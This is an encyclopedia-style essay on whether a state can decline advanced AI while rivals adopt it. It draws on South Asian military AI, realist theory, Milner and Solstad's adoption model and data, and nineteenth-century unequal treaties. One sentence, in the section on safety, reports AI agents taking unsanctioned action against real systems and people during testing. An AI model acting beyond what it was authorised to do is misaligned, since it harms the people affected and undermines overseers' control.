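# Can a state decline advanced AI while its rivals adopt it?

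## What it would mean for a state to decline AI

A state declines advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when it decides not to build or use the technology, or when it adopts it later or in fewer fields than other states do. This is a domestic policy choice, comparable to a decision about nuclear power, but it becomes a security issue when a rival adopts AI, because the rival's army and economy may then grow stronger while the state that declined has no way to counter them. Whether a state in that position can keep its independence is disputed, and much of the evidence comes from earlier technologies.

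Pakistan and India are a present-day case. Both have nuclear weapons, and their most recent military crisis was in May 2025. In a submission to the United Nations, Pakistan called for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. It argued that automated responses could make a conflict between nuclear powers hard to contain, and that AI analysis of surveillance data could give a government false confidence in a pre-emptive strike. India takes part in the same negotiations but resists categorical bans. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026) reports that India has had a Defence AI Council since 2019, has automated air defence and AI-assisted surveillance, and has tested loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find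 a target.

Pakistan is adopting military AI without waiting for the ban it has proposed. Its air force has set up AI research centres and in February 2026 completed an exercise that paired crewed aircraft with strike drones. Its army is investing in AI-enabled surveillance and drones, primarily, Khan writes, to counter India's growing technological advantage. This is consistent with the proposed ban, which covers only those autonomous weapons and not military AI in general, but it shows how hard it is for a government to hold back alone. A treaty that also bound India would make restraint easier for Pakistan, but UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules; the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the delegates settled for two more years of discussion, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming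 to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

### Where frontier AI stands

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

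Almost every other country is a customer. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that host no frontier developer. They took their definition of "frontier" from Californian law, which sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. On estimates up to July 2026, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both fall below that threshold. Schwab and colleagues write that such a jurisdiction must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Their sample includes some developing countries, but "middle power" here means only an advanced economy other than the United States and China.

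Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, put the average lag at four months for the period from January to May 2026. The lag is somewhat longer in hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open model. In August, the British government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, not how much a few months' lead matters in a war or a market.

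AI use has spread unevenly across countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. The United States, home of the strongest models, came 21st with 31.3%.

### What a state can decline, and how far

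Those rankings suggest that building AI, using it for military purposes and using it for civilian purposes are separate decisions, so a state could decline any of them.

Some British lawmakers want their country to decline artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass human abilities. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit its development, deployment and operation. More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to back the bill, and the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories did not want Britain to stop alone and also asked for an international agreement. This would be coordinated restraint, in which states agree to slow, limit or forgo a technology together.

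Military and civilian use are harder to separate than the list implies. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, electricity is a general-purpose technology that improves many sectors and takes a long time to spread through them. Horowitz gives the example of image recognition, where much the same task of identifying and tagging pictures serves both a holiday photo album and Project Maven, an American military programme for analysing drone video. A state that uses AI in its hospitals and shops therefore has some of the ingredients of military AI, and its neighbours know it. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task. The general-purpose models of 2026 fit the comparison with electricity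 better.

A state can also decline AI to different degrees. Abstention is a decision not to develop or use a technology that the state could obtain. A country that could never afford to train a frontier model is therefore not abstaining from training one, and most countries have a real choice only about whether to use AI. Slow adoption means deliberately taking up a technology later than rivals do, perhaps to see first which systems fail elsewhere. How much a state loses by waiting depends on how easily it can catch up. Horowitz expected AI with commercial origins to spread quickly between armies, giving the first adopters little advantage, and expected them to gain more from AI developed in closed defence research.

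Under selective adoption, a state uses the technology in some fields and refuses it in others. Pakistan takes this position in its diplomacy. It wants certain weapons banned but describes the peaceful uses of AI as integral to development.

Dependent adoption means using a technology that another state or its companies supply and can withdraw. It differs from declining AI outright, since the country's offices and factories may use AI widely, but the state has still forgone control over the supply, by choice or for lack of means. An open-weight model reduces the dependence because no supplier can take back a copy that already runs on domestic computers, although the state may never get the next version.

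### Why a government might want to

One reason for a state to decline AI is safety. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed cases in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. For armies, the worry is speed. Khan describes commanders who have seconds to verify a threat and tend to trust whatever the machine reports, so a misread radar signal or a stray drone could start an escalation before any political leader can intervene. These risks are a good reason for a state to keep AI out of its own command posts, but a weaker reason to think that abstaining makes it safe. A neighbour's automated air defences can still misfire at it, and an agent acting outside its developer's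 control can still reach its systems over the internet.

Another concern is jobs. A majority of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, according to a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults for CBS News in May 2026. The survey measured expectations, not jobs lost, but governments respond to what the public expects. This concern applies to civilian uses of AI and hardly at all to the army's.

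Dependence on foreign suppliers worries officials even in rich and well-defended countries. Palantir, an American company whose data-analysis software is widely used in US defence and intelligence agencies, spent years trying to win business from the Swiss federal authorities. Swissinfo reported that government documents show officials repeatedly raised concerns about adopting its technology. A Swiss army report said outsiders might be able to access sensitive data. TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts* quotes Palantir's reply that the claim had no basis and that clients keep full control. Palantir's software is not a frontier model, but a ministry that rents one from abroad has the same problem. This is a reason to decline only foreign AI, and a government that takes it seriously may conclude that it should build its own.

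There is also public opposition. In a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% thought that AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of about three points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The poll doesn't show support for declining AI, because the question was about pace and the respondents live in the country that leads in AI. The parties also differed more over how much weight to give to competition with other countries, which is what makes declining risky.

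### Three tests of whether declining works

Whether a state can decline advanced AI has no single answer, because it can lose several different things. The first test is whether it survives as an independent state, with its own government and without being annexed. The second is whether it stays free from coercion, so that its government can refuse a stronger state's demands about its trade, territory or laws without being forced to give way. The third is whether it remains prosperous.

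The Ottoman Empire in the nineteenth century shows that a state can survive without keeping full control of its own policies. It never came under direct colonial rule, and *Empires in Collision*, a Macmillan textbook chapter on the period, places it among the countries that kept their formal independence against an industrializing West. It survived at least until the First World War. Yet it lost land to Russia, France, Britain and Austria, and its reforms produced no industrial take-off. Macmillan Learning's *Chapter 19 Outlines* class it, together with Qing China, as a "semi-colony" inside a European "informal empire". Stronger powers exercised such control partly through unequal treaties, which they imposed by force or threat and which took away powers such as setting tariffs or trying foreigners.

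Conversely, a rich middle power that runs its banks and ministries on foreign AI might be very prosperous but unable to refuse its supplier's demands.

The tests affect one another over time. Horowitz points out that no country keeps military superiority for long without an economy to pay for it, and cites the Ottoman Empire and imperial China as examples. A state that declines AI in its economy but not in its army may therefore be secure for some years but eventually be unable to afford what its rivals buy. Relative growth matters more here than absolute growth, because a country's position can weaken even as its citizens become better off every year. In the extreme case, one state gains what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all other states. States that had adopted AI but fallen behind could then fail the test of survival, as could those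 that had refused it.

### Rivalry, reform and the nineteenth century

No authority above states will reliably protect them, so each must provide for its own safety. The resulting rivalry is called security competition, and it can arise even when no state is aggressive. Khan describes how this could happen in South Asia. If one government believes that the other's AI-assisted surveillance can find its airbases and missile units, it has reason to fear the opening hours of a war and to consider acting first, whatever the other side intends.

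States often responded to a stronger rival by copying it. In what historians call defensive modernization, they reformed the army, the government and the economy on the rival's model in order to resist it. Macmillan applies the term to both China and the Ottoman Empire, and notes that some people in each society held tightly to old identities and values during the reforms. A government that reforms this way changes much of what it set out to protect. To succeed, it also needs state capacity, the ability to tax, administer and enforce decisions across its whole territory, which a threatened government may not have.

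The nineteenth century is the usual comparison for AI because many states then faced roughly the same predicament, with very different results. Japan, China, Persia, Siam, Ethiopia and the Ottoman Empire all stayed formally independent while they faced European military power and were drawn into a new world economy. Of the four empires in Bentley's chapter summary in *Traditions and Encounters* (Japan, Russia, the Ottoman Empire and Qing China), Japan competed best with the West and Qing China worst. Some weak countries were also lucky in their geography, because they were buffer states between rival powers.

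The parallel is loose in several ways. These governments had troubles that foreign technology had not caused, including population growth and peasant rebellion in China and internal changes that were eroding public order in Japan, so it is hard to say how much of any outcome to blame on a late start in industry. Most of them also did not choose to go without industry. Bentley's four empires lacked the capital, free labour and infrastructure to industrialize, so they are evidence more about falling behind than about choosing to stay behind. Finally, a supplier that runs an AI model in its own data centres can switch it off, whereas an army owned the rifles it had bought.

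## Why rivalry pushes states to adopt new technology

Pakistan asks the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons while investing in military AI to keep up with India. Realist scholars of international relations, who explain what states do mainly by their need for security, would expect this. In their theory, a state's freedom to refuse a technology depends less on its own preferences than on how strong its rivals are and how likely it is to clash with them.

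### From anarchy to imitation

The theory starts from the fact that no authority exists above states, a condition scholars in this field call anarchy. The political scientist Barry Posen (1993) used the idea to analyse the break-up of Yugoslavia and relations between Russia and Ukraine. When an empire collapses, its former provinces enter the position that established states are always in. They have nobody to appeal to, and each has to judge for itself whether its neighbours are dangerous.

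Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known version of this theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A state that cannot call for help has to compare its strength with that of other states, and it becomes less secure when a rival grows stronger, even if nothing changes at home. Its government therefore watches its rivals and copies whatever has worked for them, above all in war. States that fail to copy grow weaker relative to the rest and, in extreme cases, disappear. Waltz compared this to a market, where firms adopt the methods of their most successful competitors or go out of business. Better methods can spread even if rulers don't understand why they work, because states that keep using worse ones eventually disappear.

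The theory's claim about imitation is stronger than its claim about elimination. Rulers may reform because they fear elimination, even if it seldom happens. States can also suffer lesser penalties. An essay from Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, warns that states which fail to compete at all become "subject to threats and demands". It adds that states which compete too intensively provoke diplomatic or military pushback, and concludes that "cautious" competition is the way to survive. On this version of the theory, slow adoption may be safe as long as the state keeps competing.

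The mass army is the standard example of imitation between rival states. Revolutionary France conscripted its population on a scale its enemies could not match, and some of the states it defeated later built mass armies of their own. The French army was hard to copy because it needed ordinary men who were willing to fight for the state. *War and Nationalism* (2015), an encyclopedia article, quotes Posen's judgement that the first mass army "depended ultimately upon a political revolution", whose ideology stressed the equality and community of all Frenchmen. A monarchy that wanted such soldiers therefore had to encourage nationalism among its subjects, and so adopted some of the politics it was fighting against.

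Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, extends Waltz's theory to explain why countries imitate one another's military systems. He studies Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which built modern mass armies around the start of the twentieth century by copying European ones. Their most likely enemies were one another, not the European powers they copied. Rivalry between neighbours can therefore be enough to make states adopt the world's most advanced military system, even if the countries that invented it don't threaten them.

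### How much room competition leaves

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has developed the wider claim that competition steers technology. His claim is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops to some extent by its own logic and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss arguments. The usual alternative, constructivism, is the view that people and institutions decide which technologies succeed and in what form.

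Dafoe argues that both views can be right, depending mainly on the scale considered. Under what he calls military-economic adaptationism, economic and military competition limit technology, and the society that forms around it, to a narrow set of paths. The constraint is tightest at large scales and over long periods. One state can keep out a technology for twenty years, because its rivals may not attack in that time or may not have learned to use the technology well. Over a century and across a whole continent, some state will adopt it, gain from it and put pressure on the others. A determinist could therefore be right that AI will spread through the world's armies but wrong that New Zealand's government has no choice this decade.

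Evidence over very long periods is roughly consistent with this. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues analysed key military technologies in pre-industrial societies around the world over almost 10,000 years. They found that these technologies advanced with the size of the world's population, connections between regions, and enabling inventions such as iron-working and horse riding. The size of an individual state and the sophistication of its government made little difference. As Dafoe would expect, the choices of any one government have little visible effect at that scale. However, connections between regions also spread technology through trade and migration, so the finding doesn't establish that military competition was the cause.

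Rivalry also can't be the whole explanation, because it was far more common than rapid technical progress. Gunpowder originated in China and armies throughout Eurasia used it expertly, but Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans dominated the technology by the 1700s. He models war as a tournament in which rulers spend money to win a prize and learn by doing, so those who fight most with guns improve them most. How much they spend and learn depends on political incentives and military conditions, such as how easily a ruler can raise taxes and whether guns work well against the usual enemy. Rivalry gives a state a reason to adopt a technology, but the state may lack the means, and the technology may not suit the threat it faces.

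General-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI are harder to adopt selectively. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity changed armed forces and concluded that such technologies favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the same technology. They expect AI to transform armies just as broadly. If they are right, a government that wants AI for defence but refuses it in the economy weakens its military AI.

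### A model of lobbies, governments and rivals

*Technological Change and the International System*, by political scientist Helen Milner and data journalist Sondre Ulvund Solstad, puts the theory in testable form and asks why many countries adopt many technologies faster in some periods than in others. Most countries import nearly all their technology, so adoption depends on whether and how quickly they let it in. They usually face resistance at home, because existing industries lobby against new competitors, workers fear for their jobs, and consumers worry about safety. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. In their model, governments weigh this resistance against the danger from abroad.

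In the model, a government wants to win political support and withstand challenges from other states. The model calls opponents of a new technology "firms" and those in favour "consumers", although some firms welcome new technology and some consumers dislike it. The result depends on the balance between the two camps. Each camp announces how much it will contribute, in money, votes or endorsements, for every level of support the government might give the technology. The government then chooses its level of support, *s*, between 0 and 1, where low levels mean actively blocking the technology. The camps deliver what they promised, and the higher *s* is, the more of the technology the country adopts.

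With probability *p*, the country then gets into a disagreement with a rival state, whose strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between −γ and γ (gamma). A large γ means that states differ greatly in strength. Each side chooses whether to escalate or back down, and a side that backs down loses 1. If both escalate, the side with more technology and other capabilities is more likely to win. The loser loses 1, and each side also loses *c* from the conflict, which may be a war or a hard negotiation.

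A state therefore escalates only if its chance of winning is greater than *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.2. A state with a 30% chance of winning expects to lose 0.7 through defeat and 0.2 through the conflict itself. The total of 0.9 is slightly less than the loss of 1 from backing down, so it escalates. A state with a 10% chance expects to lose 0.9 plus 0.2, or 1.1, so it does better to back down. As a result, states of similar strength end up in conflict, while a much weaker state backs down.

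Milner and Solstad define the competitiveness of the international system as τ (tau) = *p*/γ. It is high when disagreements are likely (high *p*) and when states are close in strength (low γ). Closeness matters because a little more technology helps only against rivals the state could already nearly resist. Under their formula for the security value of adoption, one more unit of *s* improves the country's expected result by τ/2. If *p* is 0.2 and γ is 2, then τ is 0.1 and the extra unit is worth 0.05. If γ doubles to 4, the extra unit is worth only 0.025, because it changes the outcome against half as many possible rivals.

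The government's choice brings the two halves of the model together. In equilibrium it picks the *s* that maximizes

3*V*(*s*; τ) + *g*<sub>f</sub>(*s*) + *g*<sub>c</sub>(*s*),

where *V* is the expected result of foreign disputes, *g*<sub>f</sub> is what the technology is worth to firms, which falls as *s* rises, and *g*<sub>c</sub> is what it is worth to consumers, which increases. *V* counts three times because a defeat hurts the government, the firms and the consumers alike. When the system becomes more competitive, each unit of *s* buys more security, so the best choice of *s* goes up. The government has more to gain from being strong. Firms also become less willing to pay for blocking a technology that might save the country, and consumers become more willing to pay for having it.

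In this model, government support for technology therefore rises with competitiveness. But as long as both camps contribute, the government's best choice lies between blocking the technology and backing it completely. Even strong rivalry leads to only partial adoption, and the extent depends on domestic politics.

The model leaves out several things that matter to a state deciding whether to decline AI. The country in the model has no allies and cannot make up for missing technology with another source of strength. Adoption always makes that country stronger, but an unreliable AI system in a command post could make a real state weaker.

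### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad tested the prediction with data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset. For each country and year, they calculated how fast units per person, such as kilometres of railway or television sets, were growing. They dropped a technology once it became outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not appear to be falling behind.

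They could not observe competitiveness directly, so they measured how concentrated power was among states. Their index uses each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. It would be 0 if all states were equal and 1 if a single state had everything. Over the period it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 and averaged about 0.30. In the model, a larger γ means more concentration and less competition, so adoption should be slower when the index is high.

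In the main regression, which has 82,567 observations, the coefficient on concentration is −0.336, with a standard error of 0.029. A fall of one standard deviation in the index, about 0.04, therefore goes with an increase of about 1.34 percentage points in the growth rate. The average technology then spreads at about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, which is about 31% faster, and its use per person doubles in roughly twelve years instead of sixteen.

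Milner and Solstad also find the relationship when they look separately at minor powers, major powers, Europe and the rest of the world. The result for minor powers is important here because most of the states that might decline AI are not great powers. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign challenge, the effect grew by about 20%. This is some evidence that the relationship reflects security concerns and not simply a general economic boom.

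It is harder to show that concentration causes the change in adoption. Technology also affects measured power, since a country that adopts steelmaking produces more steel and so scores higher on the index. When Milner and Solstad removed steel and energy from the index, the effect became slightly larger. They also found that past changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, while past adoption did not help to predict concentration. They acknowledge that this shows only which came first, and that the two probably influence each other in the long run.

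Concentration explains more of the variation in how fast technology spreads across the world as a whole than in individual countries. In the main regression, concentration and the control variables together account for about 9% of the variation (R-squared) in how fast a given technology spreads in a given country and year. When Milner and Solstad average over all countries and technologies, leaving one observation for each of 188 years, concentration alone accounts for about 40%. Part of this difference arises because averaging removes noise. The pattern still fits Dafoe's argument, which implies that the effect of competition should be visible in the world as a whole and faint in any one country.

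### Sweden's railways

Milner and Solstad illustrate the mechanism with Sweden, whose parliament debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century. An earlier public project, the Göta Canal, had been expensive and unprofitable. Large landowners feared the political consequences of industrialization, and some opponents argued that trains would spread cholera. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen obtained royal permission to build railways with private capital in 1845 and again in 1847–48, but failed to raise the money both times.

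The Crimean War, in which Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire fought Russia, broke out in October 1853, a month before Sweden's parliament opened a new session. Sweden was not in the war and at first did not expect an attack, but its politicians worried about what a war among great powers might lead to after decades of peace. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw railway finance as minister, compared railways to fortifications. Parliament soon agreed to large public investments in them. The government put Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's mechanical corps, in charge of the main lines and had him plan them with defence in mind. Sweden built its first railways in the second half of the 1850s, and by the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on them.

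Reports on the military use of railways had circulated in neighbouring Denmark for two decades, and speakers in the Swedish debate treated it as obvious. But defence had become more urgent, which makes this good evidence that fear of other states can overcome domestic resistance. It is weaker evidence that changes in the index of concentration affect adoption. Milner and Solstad report that concentration fell by a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by their own coefficient would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The war probably mattered much more to parliament than a gradual shift in the shares of world power.

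Sweden refused to build railways for decades and kept its independence, in a period when the great powers were mostly at peace. When the danger grew, it could still get the technology and the money to build it, with the state guaranteeing loans that private railway companies took out abroad. Sweden could wait because the technology remained available, and a state that is slow to adopt AI would be relying on AI remaining available too.

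### What this implies for a state that refuses AI

These results are about why adoption speeds up around the world. Milner and Solstad write that they do not try to explain why some countries adopt faster than others, and they did not study what happened to countries that declined new technology. Governments that adopt technology when they feel threatened evidently believe that it will protect them. The results don't show whether they are right, or whether a government that refused would have lost its independence, its freedom from coercion or only some of its prosperity.

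The low R-squared is also a reason not to treat adoption as inevitable. It doesn't make the estimated effect wrong, since yearly figures for single technologies are noisy. But it leaves much of the variation to domestic politics, which fits the estimate that lobbies account for half of it. A government with strong public support for keeping AI out of some field could probably do so for years, even with competition from rivals.

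Frontier AI may also fit the theory less well than tractors or telephones did. Milner and Solstad focus on demand, or how much governments want a technology, because for most of the technologies and years in their data, few states tried to stop others from getting it. They say that supply matters more for cutting-edge technology, such as chipmaking machines, and for technology closely tied to crucial military systems, such as missile guidance, so their theory may apply less well there. Advanced AI depends on chips and has military uses, so a state may want it badly and still not get it. Their data also end in 2008 and cover only physical technologies, none as easy to copy as an open-weight model.

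If power today is concentrated in the United States and China, the theory implies that other countries are under less pressure to adopt new technology than they were in more evenly balanced periods. If two states each held a quarter of the world's capabilities and 98 others shared the rest equally, the index would be about 0.34, one standard deviation above its historical average, and technologies would spread about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than at the average. This is an inference from the model, not a measurement of the present world. The index also counts soldiers and steel, while frontier AI is probably much more concentrated than either.

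The pressure would not ease equally for every country. The United States and China would still have reason to fear each other, as would India and Pakistan. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology slightly faster when military spending rose among their neighbours and the great powers. A middle power with friendly neighbours can decline AI more easily than one with hostile neighbours, however power is distributed worldwide.

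Concentration also makes it easier for the leading states to withhold technology. If only two states can supply it, both may prefer to keep their lead, whereas if many can, each has a reason to sell, especially to its adversaries' enemies, and none can stop the others. Milner and Solstad cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology despite their rivalry. No such arrangement exists for AI at present, and Chinese companies still publish open-weight models. If that changed, a state that had planned to adopt AI later might find no supplier and have to go without.

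Weaker pressure to adopt doesn't make a state safer either. Suppose a country has a strength of 0.5 in the model, and states fight only when their strengths differ by less than 0.5. The country has to back down before any rival stronger than 1. Raising γ from 2 to 4 halves the security value of adopting more technology, but it increases the share of possible rivals that are that strong from a quarter to three-eighths. Disagreements may be rarer in a concentrated system, but when one arises, the country is more likely to give in without a fight. Its government has less reason to adopt new technology because a modest gain in strength would seldom be enough to resist.

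## How stronger states forced reluctant ones to open, disarm and pay

In Milner and Solstad's model, a state that backs down before a stronger one loses a fixed amount and the dispute ends. Governments that backed down in the nineteenth century usually lost more, because they signed treaties giving up customs revenue, authority over foreigners on their own soil and sometimes part of their army, all of which they needed to resist the next demand. Several of them had deliberately kept foreigners or foreign methods at a distance until a stronger state forced them to stop.

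### Japan's restrictions and why they lasted

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, is the best-known case. Between 1633 and 1639 the shogunate sent five sets of orders to its magistrates in the port of Nagasaki. *Regulating Foreign Relations* (Vaporis, 2012) reproduces two of them. The 1635 orders barred Japanese ships from sailing abroad and set the death penalty for Japanese people who left or who returned after living abroad. The 1639 order shut out the Portuguese, whom the shogunate accused of smuggling in missionaries. A 1605 rule had already limited the size of new ships, which in effect banned building ocean-going ones.

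Historians later called this the "closed country" policy, a name that Vaporis considers misleading. Dutch and Chinese merchants kept trading at Nagasaki, the Dutch from 1641 on a small artificial island in the harbour. Other goods came through Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people in the north. The shogunate wanted to end Catholic missionaries' influence and to stop potentially hostile lords from buying European guns. It expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch had assured it that they could replace the lost trade, and trade with Korea and China then grew. The policy was closer to selective adoption than to abstention, since the shogunate accepted foreign goods as long as it controlled who received them.

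Japan's seclusion policy took few resources to enforce. The shogun directly ruled only about 15% of the country, and Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2017) point out in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* that he had no national army or treasury and no right to tax the 260 or so domains of the local lords. Seclusion still held with relative ease until the 1850s because threats from outside were weak. The English had closed their trading post voluntarily in 1623, and the Dutch had no interest in converting anyone and no European competitors left in Japan. No strong state had put serious pressure on Japan, so the policy's long survival is poor evidence that it could withstand such pressure.

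Japan's isolation also became harder to change. According to Vaporis, officials in the mid-nineteenth century called it "ancestral law", although the shoguns who began it had never meant to cut the country off.

### The Opium War and its treaty

China was the first of the large East Asian states to give way. From 1757 the Qing dynasty had confined European trade to the port of Canton, now Guangzhou, where foreigners could deal only with a licensed group of merchants called the Cohong. British merchants urged their government to demand wider access, at first with little success. They had more success selling Indian opium in China. Silver that had long flowed into the country began to flow out, and the court blamed opium, although Brandt, Ma and Rawski note in *From Divergence to Convergence* that recent research has found other possible causes. In 1839 the court sent an official, Lin Zexu,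 to end the opium trade in Canton. The merchants whose opium he seized asked the British government for protection, and Britain, which also hoped for a vast Chinese market, went to war.

The treaty that ended the war in 1842 became a model for later ones. Under its terms, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*, China opened five ports to British merchants, abolished the Cohong's monopoly and ceded Hong Kong in perpetuity. It also agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars: 6 million for the opium, 3 million for debts that Chinese merchants owed to British ones, and 12 million, more than half the total, for the cost of the British expedition. China had to pay 6 million at once and the rest by the end of 1845, with 5% interest on late payments. British troops stayed on two islands, Chusan and Koolangsoo, until China had paid in full and opened the ports.

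The treaty did not settle the original quarrel. As MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The First Unequal Treaty* points out, it left out the opium trade except for the compensation, and in 1856 Britain, now with France, began a second war. Koyama and colleagues recount that in 1858 China, already facing an Anglo-French invasion, ceded Russia about 600,000 square kilometres north of the Amur River to avoid fighting on two fronts. A state that had visibly lost to one power could expect demands from others, which risked much less by making them.

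### Perry, Kagoshima and Shimonoseki

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships into what is now Tokyo Bay, carrying a letter from President Millard Fillmore to the emperor. The text in Asia for Educators' *Letters from U.S. President Millard Fillmore* lists friendship, trade, supplies of coal and provisions, and protection for shipwrecked Americans as the only aims of the visit. It also mentions that Perry came with "a powerful squadron". He gave the Japanese several months to consider the letter, and returned in March 1854 with ten ships and 1,600 men, according to DPLA's *Commodore Perry's Expedition to Japan*.

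The shogunate signed a treaty with modest terms on 31 March 1854, without a battle. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Commodore Matthew C. Perry and the Opening of Japan*, American ships could take on provisions at two ports, a consul could live at one of them, and Japan would help shipwrecked sailors. Agreeing to these terms did not protect the shogunate from larger demands. In 1858 it signed commercial treaties with the United States and other powers, in which it opened more ports, gave up the right to set its own import tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese law.

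Two of the domains resisted by force. In 1862 samurai from Satsuma killed a British merchant who had met their lord's procession on the road, and the following year a British squadron bombarded Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima. Choshu fired on foreign ships in the Strait of Shimonoseki, and in 1864 British, French, Dutch and American warships destroyed its shore batteries. The shogunate agreed to pay a $3 million indemnity for Choshu's attacks, and in 1866 it accepted import duties of about 5% on most goods.

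### Korea

Korea kept out Western powers for longer. It drove off a French expedition in 1866. In 1871 an American force stormed several Korean forts and killed more than 200 defenders, but left without the treaty it had come for. Neither France nor the United States thought a trade agreement with Korea worth a larger war. A reluctant state can hold out against a stronger one that has little to gain from forcing it.

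Japan, which was close by, cared more. In 1875 a Japanese warship approached Ganghwa Island, which guarded the route to the Korean capital, and exchanged fire with its forts. Early in 1876 Japan sent a larger force to demand a treaty, much as Perry had done in Japan 22 years before. The Treaty of Ganghwa opened Pusan and two other ports, allowed Japanese ships to survey the coast, and put Japanese residents under their own consuls' courts. A further agreement that year exempted Japanese goods from customs duties. The treaty also declared Korea independent, which sounded like a concession but undercut China's claim to be Korea's protector.

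Japan annexed Korea in 1910. The treaty didn't make annexation inevitable, since Japan first fought wars with China and Russia over the region. But Korea, which had refused contact, failed all three tests. It lost its freedom from coercion first, then its independence, and with it control over its own economy.

### What the treaties took away

MIT Visualizing Cultures identifies three provisions as the core of the unequal treaties with China. Only the fixed tariff dates from the Treaty of Nanjing; the other two came in the agreements that followed within about two years.

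The fixed tariff limited China's import duties to 5% of the goods' value. The government could not raise them, however badly it needed money, even to protect new industries from foreign competition.

Under extraterritoriality, foreigners in China answered to their own countries' law. This also put foreign banks outside Chinese regulation, and Zurndorfer (2004) writes in *Imperialism, Globalization, and Public Finance* that they could therefore easily control the foreign exchange market.

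The most-favoured-nation clause gave each treaty power any right that China later granted to another. China therefore could not offer one power an exclusive privilege to win it as an ally against the rest. To recover a right, China had to persuade all of them.

The indemnities hurt most after China lost a war to Japan in 1894–95. The peace treaty set the sum at 200 million taels. Six days after it was signed, Russia, Germany and France forced Japan to give back the newly won Liaodong Peninsula, and China agreed to pay another 30 million taels for its return. Brandt and colleagues cite a recorded central revenue of 80 million taels a year in the 1880s. The 230 million taels equalled nearly three years of that revenue, before interest.

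China could pay the indemnity to Japan only by borrowing. The treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database provides for eight instalments over several years, but China paid in full by May 1898 with money from European lenders. Its foreign debt had been negligible before the war. Three loans of £16 million each, raised between 1895 and 1898, totalled more than the whole indemnity of about £38 million.

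An indemnity widens the gap between rivals by twice its amount, because the winner can spend the money that the loser gives up. Nagaoka (1981), in *Indemnity Consideration in Japanese Financial Policy After Sino-Japanese War of 1894-95*, calculates that Japan received about three times its annual national budget from China. The money allowed Japan to adopt the gold standard in 1897. Japanese writers argued in the press over how much should go to the armed forces, with one plan setting aside 39% and another half or more.

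A second indemnity followed in 1901, after eight powers invaded northern China during the anti-foreign Boxer uprising. It was for 450 million taels, payable over 39 years at 4% interest. Chang and Kao (2023), in *Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925*, put the total with interest at 982 million. That is an average of about 25 million taels a year, or nearly a third of the central government's annual revenue in the 1880s. Zurndorfer reports that foreign obligations already took at least a third to a half of central revenue before this, although estimates vary. China now had to pledge its customs and salt taxes as security.

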